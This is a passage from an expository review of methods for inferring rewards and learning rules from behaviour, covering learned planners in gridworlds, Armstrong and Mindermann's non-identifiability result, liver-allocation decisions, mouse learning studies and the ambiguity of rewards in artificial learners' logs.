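In both cases a neural network serves as the planner, taking a map and a reward and returning a policy. When some rewards are known, the observer adjusts the network until it reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour in those tasks, then freezes the network and adjusts the unknown rewards until it reproduces the behaviour in the remaining tasks. When no rewards are known, the observer first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

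They tested this on simulated demonstrators in grids of 196 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator was optimal. The others gave in to nearby temptations, took detours to avoid them, looked only a few steps ahead, or underestimated or overestimated the chance of slipping. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The observer saw 8,000 demonstrations and, when rewards were known, used 7,000 of these demonstrations to learn the planner. The table shows how much reward a perfect planner would earn using the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum. The last column shows how often the inferred planner and reward predicted the demonstrator's next move after the walls had changed.

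| What the observer does | Reward earned, all 12 demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the network on optimal choices only | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Trains the network on Boltzmann choices only | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learns both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
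| Learns both, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Computes optimal plans exactly, without a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The observer that started with no assumption about the planner predicted moves best for all twelve demonstrators but recovered almost nothing of the reward. It had found a wrong planner and reward that were together compatible with the observed moves, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows. The exact calculation recovered the optimal demonstrator's reward almost perfectly but predicted few of her moves, partly because several moves are often equally good. Good predictions are therefore poor evidence that an observer has found the right reward.

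Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but the network planned imprecisely, which hurt its results considerably. For all six demonstrators without noise, the observer did better by assuming optimality and calculating exactly, even though five of the six were biased. With noise, the exact method could fail badly, earning only 9% for two of the demonstrators. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach would need better networks to become practical. A better network would make the third and fourth rows more accurate, but there would be no more reason to expect it to find the right reward in the fifth.

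A more modest plan is to estimate only β, a number that represents how rational the person is. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) fits β to data separately for each kind of feedback, such as demonstrations or answers to comparison questions. In simulations and a study with people, this improved the inferred rewards even when people had systematic biases, while overestimating their rationality could make them much worse. Raising β has the same effect on behavior as scaling up the rewards, so the observer can measure β only when the scale of the rewards is known.

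Once the observer knows the demonstrator's bias, it may even help him infer the reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole, with two rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one it is.

All this concerns planners for people whose behaviour is fixed. For a learner, the network would also need her history as an input, and examples would be harder to collect. She is a beginner at each task only once, so each task yields a single run, and she brings what she learned in the first task to the second. The assumption of near-optimal behaviour also fails, since beginners do badly. The observer could instead assume that she learns almost as well as some standard algorithm.

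It is also less safe to assume that she treats similar tasks alike. Collins's participants handled small sets of pictures differently from large ones, so a learning rule estimated from the small sets would have been wrong for the large ones.

### Inferring the rule from records of learning

*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) studies how doctors' decisions about donor livers changed over the years. When a liver arrives, the doctors choose a patient from the waiting list. The observer sees the medical details of each possible match and the doctors' choice, but no rewards. The reward is a weighted sum of eight features, such as age and blood values. The doctors don't know the right weights and learn them from experience.

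The first version of the method treats the reward as unknown but assumes nearly all of the learning rule. It assumes that the doctors update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose by a Boltzmann formula with a known β. Each result shifts their beliefs by an amount that depends on how uncertain they were. The observer guesses the true weights and the doctors' starting beliefs, works out which unseen rewards would explain the choices, and uses those rewards to improve the guess, repeating these steps until the guess stops changing.

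The second version assumes only that beliefs change smoothly. It recovers the weights that the doctors acted on at each moment, but it gives no estimate of the true reward because nothing in it links beliefs to rewards. Assuming less about the learning rule therefore leaves the observer with only a description of the behaviour.

The simulations show how much the first version relies on Bayes' rule. With three simulated doctors who updated in this way, its error in the true weights was between 0.14 and 0.15. A standard method that ignores learning had errors between 0.22 and 0.27. But with a doctor who gradually learned the true weights and then partly forgot them, the two errors were almost the same, 0.246 and 0.251. (Giving every feature the same weight produced an error of 0.477.)

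Hüyük and colleagues applied the second version to 2,500 liver donations from American records. The inferred weight on a measure of blood clotting was very small in 2000 and grew much larger in the following years. A scoring system that relied heavily on this measure came into use in 2002. The method found the change without any information about the scoring system, which is good evidence that it tracks behaviour. But doctors may have changed their choices because they had learned what helps patients or because they were following a new guideline, and the inferred weights would look the same in both cases. Hüyük and colleagues say they do not claim to identify anyone's real intentions.

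Neuroscientists usually start from the other side, by taking the reward as given and inferring the rule. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making*, analysed 78,000 choices by 13 mice. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse got water if it turned a wheel to report the correct side. The model gives each mouse one weight for the pattern and one for its general liking for one side. After each choice, the rule changes weight k by

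$$\Delta w_k = \alpha_k\,(r - b_k)\,\epsilon\,(1-p)\,x_k$$

Here r is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for an error, and p is the probability the mouse had assigned to its choice. The sign ε is +1 for a rightward choice and −1 for a leftward one, x_k is the input for the weight, α_k is a learning rate and b_k is a baseline. With a single learning rate and no baselines, 30% of the average change in the weights lay in the direction the rule predicted, compared with 92% with separate learning rates and baselines.

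The baselines bring back the ambiguity. If both are −0.5, a correct choice counts as 1.5 and an error as 0.5, so even an error makes the mouse more likely to repeat it. Ashwood and colleagues describe the baseline as adjusting the "effective reward", and conclude that the mice don't learn in the direction that would earn them the most. That conclusion depends on water being the only reward. The same numbers would fit a mouse that has no baseline but enjoys turning the wheel, with a reward of 0.5 for every turn plus 1 for the water. The data can limit this reinterpretation, though. If the two weights have different baselines, no single reward can replace both, so the learning rule must differ from the simple one in some way.

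Researchers chose the formula above in advance. *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (Liu, Geadah and Pillow, 2025) replaces it with a network that takes the current weights, the pattern, the choice and the reward, and returns the change in the weights. A second network also uses information from earlier trials. Both networks predicted the choices of mice not used in training better than the standard formula did, and the second did best. In the rule it inferred, mice change their weights more after a run of rewarded choices. The puzzling response to errors appeared here too. *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning* applies a related approach to single animals, while Liu and colleagues pool data from many mice because their networks need a lot of it.

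They call the task under-constrained because many different networks fit about equally well. When they repeated the fit from several random starts, the inferred rules varied somewhat, but the main features stayed the same. They attribute their success partly to the tendency of neural networks to find smooth functions first. The observer in the canteen needed the same smoothness assumption to generalize from three known colleagues to a fourth.

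The mouse data can't supply the rest of the relabelling. All the mice worked for the same water in the same task, so the records don't show how the rule would treat another reward. The network hardly needs the reward as an input, because it also receives the pattern and the choice, which together determine whether the choice was correct. If the experimenters had recorded errors as 1 and correct choices as 0, a network could have reversed that input and fit the data equally well. A good fit therefore can't confirm that the mice want water, and we believe they do because they were presumably thirsty.

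Other researchers have had language models propose learning mechanisms as short programs, usually for choices between options whose payoffs change over time. The experimenter sets these payoffs, and the programs normally treat them as the rewards. A short program is easier to understand than a network. But if it subtracts a little from every payoff before updating, researchers still have to decide whether this is a quirk of learning or a negative reward that the experimenter overlooked, such as boredom.

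### Looking inside the learner

If the learner is a computer program, an observer with its code and training logs can read off the step size, the starting estimates, β and any bonus for exploring. The observer then no longer has to guess from the program's choices how much of its behavior is due to each of these and how much to the reward.

If the banana-lover and the apple-lover are written as programs, someone who reads their logs can even tell them apart. After a first banana, one log records a reward of 10 and an estimate that rises from 0 to 0.2. The other records a reward of 7, a correction of 3, and the same rise in the estimate.

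It is still unclear which number is the reward. The programmer called the 7 a reward and the 3 a correction, but the program would run the same way if both had other names. Perhaps the 7 stands for taste and the 3 for the pleasure of eating what her family always praised. In that case she would want bananas after all, and the log would be the same.

An observer studying a brain has to find these quantities before he can interpret them. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) is part of a line of research that tries to use neural activity to distinguish learning rules. Neural recordings could show whether a correction takes place between tasting a fruit and learning from it. But to decide which signal represents enjoyment, researchers would probably look for one that rises when people get things they are known to like. They would then be relying on known rewards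 again, and would have to assume that the signal means the same for a banana as it did for a known reward such as fruit juice.

Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice, a poker player who may want either money or Bob's affection. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates her chance of winning from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half, so that Bob can win. But if the number in the second program is actually her chance of losing, that program also describes someone who wants the money.

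An observer could test this by checking whether the number rises when Bob looks confident. If it does, it seems to be Alice's chance of losing, provided she takes confidence as a sign of good cards. If she takes it as a sign that he is bluffing, the same number is her chance of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the more practical test of watching Alice when she already knows Bob's hand. If she then calls with the better cards, we would say she wants the money. They point out that this already takes many normative assumptions, including that she chooses what will get her what she wants when she has nothing left to work out.

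With artificial learners, the reward in the log is the one the programmer used for training, which may not be what the learner came to want. Suppose a robot earned a point for every banana it fetched, and the bananas were always on the left. If someone later moves the bananas to the right and the robot still goes left, the log correctly records that it learned from bananas. But the robot might want bananas and be making a mistake, or it might want whatever is on the left. This is the same ambiguity between reward and planner, and it remains even when the observer knows the learning rule completely.
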